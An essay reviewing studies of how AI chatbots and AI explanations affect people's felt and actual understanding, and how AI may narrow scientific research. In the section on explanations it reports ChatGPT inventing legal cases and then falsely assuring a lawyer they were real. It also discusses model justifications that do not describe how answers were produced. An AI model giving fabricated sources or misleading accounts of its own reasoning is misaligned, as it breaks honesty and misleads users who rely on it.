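| Study | Design | Model | Felt understanding | Measured understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aslanov and Felmer | 102 students used a chatbot, read the same text directly or read nothing | ChatGPT-4.5 | Chatbot users' ratings fell most after they wrote an explanation | Chatbot users explained less accurately than direct readers |
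| Fernandes and colleagues, study 1 | 246 people solved logic problems with AI; an earlier sample had worked without it | GPT-4o | Thought they had 16.5 of 20 right | – (12.98 right with AI) |
| Fernandes and colleagues, study 2 | 452 people solved logic problems with or without AI | ChatGPT | AI users overestimated their scores despite a bonus for accuracy | – (higher scores with AI) |
| Bastani and colleagues | High school students practised mathematics with a chatbot, with a hint-giving version or without AI | GPT-4 | Students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice their decline | 17 percent lower on an unaided test with the ordinary chatbot; little or no harm with hints |
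| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 201 people practised reading comprehension with AI or with general tips | GPT-5 | – | Worse without AI afterwards |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates studied with or without AI | ChatGPT | – | Lower on a test 45 days later |
| Melumad and Yun | Seven experiments, 10,462 people, LLM or web search | ChatGPT, among others | LLM users felt they had learned less | No test; blind judges rated LLM users' advice lower |
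| Maier and colleagues | 704 people practised fractions with or without AI | An LLM assistant | All groups underestimated their scores | Unaided test; AI users who got feedback on their reliance did better |
| Karell and colleagues | 193 and about 1,900 people read AI or human history summaries | GPT-4o | – | Better recall of facts after AI summaries |
| *ChatGPT-generated help* | 274 people practised mathematics with AI help, human help or none | ChatGPT | – | 17 percent gain with AI help, 1.85 percent with none |
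| *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* | People practised mathematics with an LLM tutor, LLM peers, both or neither | LLM tutor and peers | The group with only peers found the test easier than the tutor or control group | 59 percent with the tutor, 42 percent without help |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about learning comes from what each study compared AI with. Karell's participants were all given a text to read, so the AI summary saved them no work and only had to be clearer than a blog post or a Wikipedia article. Melumad and Yun's web searchers had to open several pages and combine the information themselves, which the LLM did for the other group. In the hint study, the comparison group got no help, so it is unsurprising that people learned more with ChatGPT's help.

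AI seems to hurt learning mostly when it replaces work that would have taught people something. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer had 91 students research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen with ChatGPT-3.5 or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less mentally demanding but explored the subject in less depth. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people in the logic study rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and often just copied the problem in. Maier and colleagues describe research in which access to an LLM had no average effect on understanding. People who had it generate solutions understood less, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. This is only a correlation, and keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations.

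The tests also measured different things. A short summary can help people remember the main facts but, like the invented diabetes summary, leave out the conditions they need to answer a what-if question. So Karell's readers could have learned more facts than Wikipedia's readers and still have understood the strike less well. A score on a practice problem done with AI is an even weaker measure of what a person understands, since that person may have contributed nothing to the answer.

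The feeling of understanding is harder to compare across the studies, because the researchers asked about it in different ways and at different moments. Fernandes and colleagues asked people about a score they had earned jointly with ChatGPT. Aslanov and Felmer asked people about their own ability to explain, before and after they tried. Melumad and Yun waited until people had written their advice, then asked how much they had learned. After the same session with a chatbot, a person could honestly rate the joint score high and their own learning low.

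The kind of task probably matters too. Maier's participants practised a procedure, while Aslanov and Felmer's had to explain things such as zippers. This could be why only the latter were overconfident, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment, chatbot users did worse than people who read the same text directly, and effort does not easily explain the difference. Neither group had to search for anything or combine sources, and the chatbot users did slightly more work because they had to ask the questions. If they skimmed the answers, each group's reading time should show it. If they read just as carefully and still explained the material less well, something about getting an explanation from a chatbot must have interfered with learning.

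## Explanations that AI systems give of their own answers

Someone who asks a chatbot how a zipper works wants to understand zippers. A lender deciding whether to believe an AI system's forecast that a borrower will default may also want to understand the system itself, including why it made this forecast and what it would have forecast for a different borrower. Three kinds of text are supposed to explain this.

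A feature-based explanation lists the facts about the borrower that raised or lowered the predicted risk, and by how much. A separate program works this out by changing the inputs and recording how the prediction changes. A reasoning trace is text that some LLMs generate before they answer, and it reads like someone working through the problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of it. A justification is text that a model generates after the answer to support it, for example when a user asks "Why?"

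### Why a justification need not describe what produced the answer

Suppose an LLM answers that the capital of France is Paris, and the user asks it to explain. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the model produces the explanation the same way it produced "Paris", by predicting one piece of text after another. It doesn't use a record of the calculations behind its first answer. If it has no access to those calculations, its explanation cannot be a report of them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't create a record of the calculations.

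The explanation may still give a good reason to believe the answer, such as that the French government sits in Paris, but this fact about France reveals nothing about the model. This difference mattered for two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases, and he took this as evidence that its earlier output was correct.

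Even if Sarkar's argument is right, a justification could happen to be accurate. He mentions one study in which LLMs' accounts of which inputs mattered did about as well as a standard feature-based method, though he cites several others in which models misdescribed the reasons for their outputs. The argument also assumes that models have no usable access to their own processing, which needs to be tested by experiment.

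A model generates its answer with its reasoning trace as part of the input, so the trace can affect the answer. However, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to that of the answer. A user therefore can't assume that a sensible trace led to the answer below it.

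### Ratings before and after a test

Sarkar's objection does not apply to feature-based explanations, because a program calculates them from the model's behaviour. People can still overestimate how much they learn from them. Several researchers had already speculated that explanations of AI create an illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues' *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) reports what they believed to be the first systematic test of this idea.

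Participants played private lenders on an invented website. A model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default, and a table showed 16 loan requests with their predicted risks. Red shading marked facts that raised a borrower's predicted risk, and blue marked facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 percent, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted.

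These contributions are Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The program adds the facts about a borrower one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each fact makes. The contributions always add up to the prediction:

predicted risk = starting value + sum of the contributions

A correct explanation can still lead someone to a wrong answer about what the model would do in a different case. Suppose a model gives a risk of 30 percent to borrowers with a good credit record and a degree, 40 percent to those who lack one of the two, and 90 percent to those who lack both. For a borrower who lacks both, the bad credit record adds 10 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The missing degree also gets 30, and these two contributions plus the baseline risk of 30 add up to 90. A lender who sees these contributions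 might expect a borrower with a bad record and a degree to have a risk of 60 percent, but the model gives 40.

Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people on moderated video calls and 107 people who worked alone online. The participants explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict. Then they saw their scores. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 7 meant knowing how much each fact counted and how the facts interacted. The online group also rated it beforehand, when they had seen only the predictions.

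| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing the predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants who had a moderator rated their own understanding lower after writing an explanation, much as people do after trying to explain how a zipper works. Writing one made little difference to the ratings of online participants, who spent about 7 minutes on it, compared with 11 for the moderated group. Taking the eight-question test did not lower ratings in either group. Online participants averaged only 2.66 correct answers and moderated participants 2.85, when guessing would have produced 1.86. The online participants lowered their ratings only after they saw their scores.

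The study had no control group whose members only rated their own understanding repeatedly. But repetition probably doesn't explain much of the online result, because those ratings stayed almost level through two rounds and then fell by a full point. The results are good evidence that people overrated their understanding of the model after seeing explanations of it.

The results are weaker evidence that the explanations caused the overestimate. The online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 points afterward. Nobody tested them before they saw the explanations, so they may have learned enough from them to justify the increase.

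### Adding an LLM's text to the charts

Charts of feature-based explanations are hard to read, and an LLM can describe them in ordinary language. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven such charts, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and defective circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once with text from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale. Trust in the predictions rose by 0.26.

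The study did not measure actual understanding. Participants did not have to predict what a model would do or answer a what-if question, so the increase could be real comprehension, an illusion or some of each. The increase was largest among people who seldom used such tools, perhaps because they had the most to learn or because they were the least able to judge what they had learned.

The text about circuit boards also cited an earlier study in which such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone understand it. The pages with text had much more to read, yet participants spent only about 5 percent longer on them, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

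Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether written explanations of forecasts improve decisions, but used LLMs in place of human readers. The forecasts predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and the method that produced the explanations had earlier scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 in automated grading. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then judged, for example, how far off each forecast would be. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgements, the explanations never reliably improved accuracy.

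In one task, the researchers sometimes substituted the explanation of a different week's forecast, and the LLM readers were about as accurate and confident as with the right one. In another, they gave the forecasting model false figures for past electricity use. The LLM readers flagged 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15 percent with one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false figures, which apparently made a bad forecast look reasonable.

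None of this is evidence about people, who may respond differently. But Truss and colleagues could have used the same kind of substitution to test people. If people felt they understood a model just as well after reading text about the wrong patient, the feeling could not have come from information about the right patient.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

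There were five groups of 25, one of which saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or a dual explanation, which argued both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications and dual explanations.

People found 83 percent of the justifications helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72 percent of the dual explanations, 64 percent of the summaries and 57 percent of the traces. Yet R1 produced the answers and a different model wrote the justifications, so they could not be reports of how R1 had reached its answers. People clearly felt that they understood something the text could not show them. The low rating for traces is less surprising, since raw traces are often long and hard to follow.

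The next table gives the percentages of right answers and wrong answers that people accepted as right, and the percentage of all their judgements that were correct.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Justification | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
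| Dual explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The researchers conclude that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether the answers are right or wrong, and that only the dual explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion. Justifications made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Traces made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they helped people judge as accurately as dual explanations did. Summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as dual explanations did, but the improvement was smaller than with dual explanations.

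People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw the dual explanation, but they still accepted almost half. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point improvement over seeing the answer alone could easily be due to chance. Dual explanations resemble Sarkar's suggestion that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it cannot, then give arguments for and against its answer.

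Whether people found a trace helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 87 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56 percent, compared with 67 percent).

In a larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning changes how well people judge their own performance. It built on Fernandes's earlier study of people who solved law-school admission problems with ChatGPT. This time 559 people worked on ten problems, five of which the AI alone got right. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with a summary of its reasoning, or the full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer.

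People who saw only the answer got 6.18 problems right but thought they had got 7.92, while those who also saw a summary got 6.11 right but thought they had got 8.07. The summaries increased trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a 5-point scale, but did not improve scores or reliably change how much people overestimated them. People's confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better with summaries. In all three groups, it was only 5 to 7 points higher for right answers, on a 100-point scale.

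People who saw full traces did worse. They solved 5.46 problems on average and estimated 7.91. But they used gpt-oss-20b, which is more verbose than the GPT-5 model the other groups used, so the trace may not be the cause. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone uses the same model for both groups, and it suggests that explanations are not the main source of the overconfidence. People who saw no reasoning still overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems.

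### An experiment in which explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also used law-school admission questions and found a large benefit from explanations. They gave 80 university students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent of the questions right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5 percent right, compared with 60 percent for the AI alone.

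Students gained 24 points with the explanations. Sixteen of those points came from choosing the AI's answer more often when it was right (89.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent). The other 8 came from correcting the AI's mistakes more often (47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent), though students still failed to correct more than half of them.

In this experiment, students with the explanations performed best and also rated their own understanding highest, at an average of 4.40 out of 5. Those who instead saw the AI's probability for each possible answer rated theirs at 3.26 and got 47 percent right.

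This result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Fernandes and colleagues that summaries did not raise scores on the same kind of question. A written case for an answer may be more useful than a summary of a model's reasoning. The students in the smaller study also had more room to improve. Without explanations, they did worse than if they had copied every answer from the AI, while Fernandes's participants already did better than the AI. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 students.

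Explanations did not help with every task, either. Cohen and colleagues had 27 other students work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then barely changed, to 48.8 percent, when they saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph from an LLM or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

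### What a reader can check

A reader can judge an AI's explanation of its answer to a law-school admission test question from the question alone, without knowing the subject or anything about the AI. Suppose a question states that every bank that raised its fees lost customers, and that Northbank lost customers. If the AI's explanation concludes that Northbank raised its fees, a careful reader can see that this doesn't follow, because Northbank may have lost customers for another reason.

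An explanation of a physics problem may rely on a wrong formula that a physicist would notice but a high school graduate would not. Fluent writing won't help the graduate find the mistake. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they immediately knew a problem's answer judged 80 percent of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. People who could not solve the problem were right 47 percent of the time without an explanation and 51 to 59 percent with one. The groups were small, but it seems that the content of an explanation sometimes helped even people who couldn't solve the problem.

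Some claims can't be checked by reasoning. The New York lawyers would have had to search a legal database to discover that the cases did not exist, however closely they read ChatGPT's assurances. Sarkar therefore favours links to sources, which a reader can follow, over a model's account of itself.

People don't always check an explanation, even when they can. The students who missed more than half of the AI's errors could see each question. Others read explanations by human experts, which were just as easy to check, and got only 55.5 percent of the questions right. The visual puzzles were also on the screen, but comparing a paragraph with a pattern of shapes takes effort. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this effort may be why explanations did not help with the puzzles, but they can't be sure because the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed.

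Checking an explanation against the question shows whether the answer is right, but not how the AI arrived at it, which often doesn't matter. Sarkar gives the example of an AI that writes spreadsheet formulas, whose users need to know what the formula does far more than how the model produced it. They can test an explanation of the formula on a few rows.

A lender who wants to know how a model treats borrowers needs to understand the model, which reading text alone cannot ensure. If a chatbot rejects an applicant and states that the applicant's credit record counted most, the statement may fit everything the lender knows about lending and still be false. To check it, the lender has to change the credit record, leave everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues could run this test by entering an invented borrower and viewing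 the predicted risk. Those who worked online spent less than four of their ten minutes exploring the system and later answered a third of the test questions correctly.

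## The argument about AI in scientific research

A lender can test an explanation of a credit model by changing one fact about a borrower. Scientists often have no such simple check, because they use AI to study things that nobody yet understands. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could lead science into a phase "in which we produce more but understand less". Messeri is an anthropologist and Crockett a psychologist, and they do not oppose all use of AI in research. Their argument has five steps:

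1. Scientists are short of time, money and attention, and AI tools promise to make them more productive and more objective.
2. Because the tools seem free of human limitations, scientists come to trust them as they would trust a knowledgeable colleague.
3. Scientists who trust a tool in this way overestimate how much they themselves understand.
4. Research done with AI spreads because it is fast and cheap, and it crowds out the questions, methods and viewpoints that AI handles badly.
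5. The illusions keep scientists from noticing what they have lost.

Messeri and Crockett cite published evidence for parts of the first three steps. The last two are mostly predictions, which they made in 2024 because they thought the risks would be much harder to address once AI was deeply embedded in research.

### Four jobs for AI

Messeri and Crockett read publications about what AI could do for research and found four roles. One, the Oracle, searches and summarises the literature, and may suggest hypotheses. Scientists have good reason to want one, since researchers published 3.3 million science and engineering articles in 2022, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026). A biologist could ask an Oracle which proteins are linked to a disease instead of reading several hundred papers.

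A Surrogate produces data in place of the thing under study. For example, a psychologist who can't afford a thousand participants might have an LLM fill in her questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different person. A Quant analyses data that are too large or complex for people to handle, for example by labelling the type of every cell in a huge set of samples. An Arbiter judges research. A journal editor might use one to screen submissions or predict which findings other laboratories could reproduce.

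The roles create work for one another. Surrogates generate so much data that researchers need Quants to analyse it, and the resulting papers give Arbiters more to judge and Oracles more to summarise. But these are roles that researchers have proposed, so the publications are good evidence that the idea of AI appeals to scientists and much weaker evidence of how scientists use it day to day.

### From tool to colleague

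Messeri and Crockett think scientists are starting to trust AI tools in the way they trust one another. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks were objective rather than subjective, called for deliberation rather than intuition, or involved heavy or difficult work. Research has all these features, so they infer that scientists are especially likely to trust AI. They also quote researchers who describe AI tools as "partners for scientists" and praise the tools for overcoming human limits.

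This is a reasonable inference, but the experiments were about other people and other tasks, and did not measure how much scientists trust the tools in their own laboratories. The researchers quoted were describing what AI might become. Someone who uses a tool every week sees its mistakes, and may trust it much less than someone writing about its future.

It is also uncertain whether treating AI as a colleague makes the illusion worse, because help from a search engine raised people's opinion of their own abilities but help from a conversational agent did not.

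### Predicting without explaining

A scientist has an illusion of explanatory depth when she believes, because her AI tool handles a phenomenon well, that she understands it more deeply than she does. Messeri and Crockett give the example of a scientist who concludes that she understands a phenomenon because her Quant predicts it with 97 percent accuracy. She commits the prediction-explanation fallacy by treating a model built for prediction as though it explained what produced the data.

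Shiffrin and colleagues recall an example of what can go wrong. In 1886, Simon Newcomb noted that the use of quinine, a fever drug, rose and fell with fever itself. People took more quinine where fever was common, but the drug did not cause the fever.

Suppose a researcher trains a model to identify towns with a serious fever problem from their quinine sales. Half of the thousand towns in the data have the problem, and the model classifies 97 percent of the towns correctly. The model would be excellent for deciding where the health ministry should send doctors. But if the ministry used it to predict the effect of banning quinine, the model would predict that the fever would vanish, because sales would fall to zero. In fact, just as many people would fall ill, and they would have no medicine. The model's accuracy in towns where fever drove sales doesn't show that it can predict what happens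 when sales change for another reason.

A person can show understanding by making accurate predictions, but the 97 percent success rate is weak evidence of the researcher's understanding. The model can predict only while the towns go on as before, so it is useless for answering the ministry's what-if question. The predictions also come from the model, and without it the researcher might do no better than anyone else.

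As evidence that people make this kind of error, Messeri and Crockett cite the experiments on borrowed knowledge and the study in which people overrated their understanding of a lending model. None of these studies tested scientists in their own fields. For scientists, they cite research that found considerable overoptimism in claims based on the performance of machine-learning models. They think this overoptimism probably arose because researchers outside computer science did not understand the limits of machine prediction.

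Overoptimistic claims are a real problem, but they do not show what the researchers thought they understood. A scientist with private doubts can still publish too strong a claim out of carelessness or because journals prefer strong claims. Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether expertise protects scientists from these illusions. They expect less risk when a scientist uses AI for something she could have done herself, such as writing a familiar kind of program, because she can tell when a result is too good to be true.

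### A narrower science

The other two illusions concern science as a whole. Messeri and Crockett call a field of research a scientific monoculture when one approach has displaced the rest. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is more efficient, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. They fear that AI will create scientific monocultures because it makes some kinds of research so much easier than others.

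Scientists in a monoculture could have an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing that they were exploring every hypothesis they could test when they were exploring only those that AI tools can test. For example, researchers who study loneliness might turn to AI because it can analyse millions of social media posts. They would learn a great deal about how lonely people write, but hardly anyone would still spend months in a care home finding out what it is like to eat alone there. The researchers would be under the illusion if they took the questions that posts can answer to be all the questions about loneliness.

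When social scientists started running studies online, they came to rely more on questionnaires and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run on a web page. A convenient tool can evidently change what scientists measure, but in 2024 Messeri and Crockett could only predict that AI would do so.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested the prediction on 41.3 million research papers. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and come from biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every such paper and flagged no others.

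The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

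So individual scientists seem to gain while their fields narrow, much as Messeri and Crockett feared. The comparison of individuals is hard to interpret, though, because ambitious scientists in well-funded groups may adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway. The study also defines AI broadly. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, notes that the definition extends back to early machine learning, so the results are mainly about Quants and can't show what happens when scientists use an LLM as an Oracle.

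The six disciplines also exclude the human sciences, where many questions depend on context and are hard to quantify. Messeri and Crockett expected the greatest distortion in these fields. A fall of under 5 percent in the natural sciences and medicine is therefore compatible with a larger fall in sociology or with none.

Even if AI did cause the narrowing, the study is not evidence of an illusion, because nobody asked the scientists how broad they believed their fields were. James Evans, one of the researchers, thinks incentives push scientists to improve on what is already known, a view set out in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. Chemists who respond to such incentives could narrow their field while knowing that they are ignoring interesting questions because the work would take too long to publish.

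Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking scientists in each field whether its range of topics had grown or shrunk over ten years, and comparing the answers with the publication record. If scientists in the fields that narrowed most were also the most likely to think their field had broadened, that would be good evidence for the illusion.

### How success could mislead a whole field

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates what could happen when an approach looks more successful than it is and scientists copy whatever looks successful. Each simulated scientist takes measurements in an artificial world that contains some regular patterns and a lot of noise. Her theory is a small neural network fitted to her measurements. The scientists share data, and those whose theories do badly copy parts of theories that seem to do better.

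The simulated scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected. Louis and Dubova built the simulated world, so they can also measure how well the theory captures it. They call the difference between apparent and actual success an illusion of understanding. Across 2,301 simulations, theories looked better than they were, and the difference grew as the world became more complex. The illusion appeared even when scientists did not learn from each other.

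Copying theories that seemed successful made the illusion worse. When the scientists strongly preferred such theories, the theories within a community became more alike. As this preference grew stronger, the worst theories improved (a correlation of .36), but the best ones declined (-.57), and the average hardly changed. The scientists abandoned bad ideas efficiently and then stopped exploring, so they were less likely to find an excellent one.

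Louis and Dubova also used an optimisation program to find the conditions that would make theories look as good as possible. The search produced a strong preference for success and theories flexible enough to fit the noise. Compared with randomly chosen conditions, these conditions ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success.

Part of this illusion comes from the design, in which simulated scientists judge their theories on the same data they used to build them. Almost any flexible model does better on such data than on new data. Many real scientists hold back some data to test their theories. The size of the gap between apparent and actual success is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes apparent success as an average error and actual success as an average percentage error. The percentile ranks avoid this problem because they compare each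 kind of success only with itself.

The simulated world contains no AI, so the study can't confirm a prediction about AI, but it shows how the fourth and fifth steps of the argument could work together. If papers that use AI attract more citations than their contribution to understanding warrants, and scientists choose their methods based on who gets cited, scientists in a field could converge on AI methods and feel that they were making excellent progress. The citation advantage Hao and colleagues found is consistent with the first condition, but nobody has measured whether the citations are deserved. Louis and Dubova warn that their results may apply little to real science, because they depend heavily on the structure of the world and on what scientists are able to theorise.

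### Tools that seem to have no point of view

The third illusion is the illusion of objectivity. An AI tool reflects its developers and its training data, but a scientist under this illusion believes that it has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view.

Suppose a funding agency trains an Arbiter on thirty years of its own decisions to get rid of its reviewers' favouritism. If the reviewers favoured famous universities, the Arbiter will probably favour them too. Its rankings are numbers with no reviewer's name attached, so applicants may find them harder to challenge than the old decisions. Messeri and Crockett point out that people who build such tools make dozens or even hundreds of judgements about training data and methods, and that these judgements are no longer visible once other teams adopt the finished tool.

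They cite plenty of evidence that losing varied viewpoints would harm research. Teams whose members think differently from one another solve problems better, especially complex ones, and more demographically diverse teams produce work that other scientists cite more. Scientists' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender, so a less diverse profession would probably study fewer topics. But the claim that AI will reduce this variety is again a prediction, and they do not report measuring the false belief. The agency's director might know that the Arbiter is biased and use it because she thinks the reviewers were worse. She could be wrong about the reviewers without believing that the Arbiter is neutral.

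### Illusions without AI

Scientists could deceive themselves long before they had AI. In a 2026 essay in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Shiffrin and colleagues argue that most scientists, most of the time, believe they understand more than they do. The essay drew a series of published replies.

One of their examples is Isaac Newton. In the 1690s, someone asked him which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of it was wrong, because it would have given incorrect answers to what-if questions about slightly different versions of the problem.

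Most of their examples concern simple statistics. In Canadian figures from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 vs. 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 vs. 1.97). Yet in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 vs. 1.95), because 85 percent of them lived in Quebec, where both groups had smaller families. A researcher with only the national figures could easily invent a plausible reason why English speakers preferred larger families, and feel that she had explained something.

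Examples like these show that statistics is harder than it looks, but to show that scientists have illusions about it, one would also have to find out how well they think they understand it. For this, Shiffrin and colleagues rely on their own experience with other scientists. They also describe a two-page puzzle about the weights of boys and girls, published by Frederic Lord in 1967, that respected statisticians still disagree about. Some of those statisticians blame an ambiguity in the question. If they are right, those who disagree may understand the puzzle well and be answering different questions.

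Several respondents complain that the essay calls too many things illusions. In *Scientific Misunderstanding* (2026), Kellen and Spektor object that it never properly defines an illusion of understanding, and that its general message is true but too broad to be very useful. In *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (2026), Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello suggest that such imprecision may encourage illusions. Shiffrin and colleagues had deliberately left their terms vague to allow for readers who use them differently.

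The replies are right about this, because if every incomplete explanation were an illusion, every scientist would always have one, and the word would no longer identify a correctable mistake. Heck proposes to keep it for narrower cases, such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how limited its scope is. An aircraft manufacturer that tests its wings in a wind tunnel because it doesn't fully trust the equations is not under an illusion, since it knows its understanding is incomplete.

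Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Understanding Is For* that we should ask whether a person's understanding is adequate for her purpose, rather than whether it is complete. The health ministry understood enough about fever to send doctors to the right towns, and would have gone wrong only if it had used the same understanding to decide on a ban. This standard is helpful, but it leaves the risk that people will misjudge what their understanding is adequate for.

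*All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* argues that no theory can do without illusions, and that they become a problem only when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding. But the paper calls any simplification an illusion. A physicist who leaves friction out of a calculation knows that she has done so, and the calculation is useful to her partly because she knows when friction will make it inaccurate. If she had forgotten about friction, she would be under an illusion, and it is hard to see how that would be useful.

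The commentators also disagree with the essay's view of formal models, which state a theory in equations or computer code. Shiffrin and colleagues think such models magnify the illusion because they are precise and often predict well. Heck thinks they help expose it, since a precise prediction can be clearly wrong. He recommends preregistration for a similar reason. Researchers who write down their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data can't later persuade themselves that they expected whatever they found.

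Both views of formal models can be right, because much depends on how severely scientists test the models. The quinine model would have kept looking excellent in any number of ordinary towns, but one town where a shipwreck had cut off the quinine supply would have revealed the mistake. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation for experiments in *Don’t forget the world outside the lab*. They think scientists overestimate how far laboratory results hold elsewhere, and that working on applied problems with people from other disciplines can show them where the results stop holding.

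If scientists have illusions of understanding without AI, it is harder to blame AI for the ones they have with it. A biologist who overrates her understanding of a protein after using a Quant might have overrated it just as much after fitting a regression line. To find out whether the Quant made a difference, a researcher would have to compare her with similar biologists who used older methods, and so far these authors have not reported such a comparison. Shiffrin and colleagues expect easy access to AI answers to increase the illusion, but they are fairly relaxed about the use of algorithms that nobody fully understands. They think the progress of fields such as biology suggests that relying on such algorithms is reasonable and perhaps unavoidable.

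### When the machine is right

Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models and fewer invented facts would not remove the illusions, because the illusions come from how scientists extend trust, choose questions and interpret results. Tools that seem more human might even make the illusions worse.

For some errors this is clearly true. If the quinine model's only data were sales figures, no improvement to the model would reveal what causes fever. Huang (2026) makes the general point in *Understanding as Designed Projection* that an analysis cannot recover structure that nobody measured.

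But a more capable system might, besides fitting the figures, warn the researcher that sales are probably a result of fever and suggest that she look for towns where the supply had failed. She would still have to take in the warning, but she would have a better chance of avoiding the fallacy. Better systems can also handle questions that earlier ones could not, so scientists could test a wider range of hypotheses with AI. The claim that better AI gives no guarantee is therefore convincing, but the claim that it cannot help would be much less so.

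Cruz (2026) applies the worry about illusions to LLMs in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*. Cruz grants that LLMs are a major technological development but holds that they are not useful for every task. Cruz attributes the growth in their capabilities mainly to more computing power and data, and argues that they still work in the same basic way, based on how often pieces of text or images occur together.

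If this description is meant as a limit on what LLMs can do, results from 2026 count against it. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A system that can produce new formal proofs can do more than the phrase "occur together" suggests, whatever is going on inside it.

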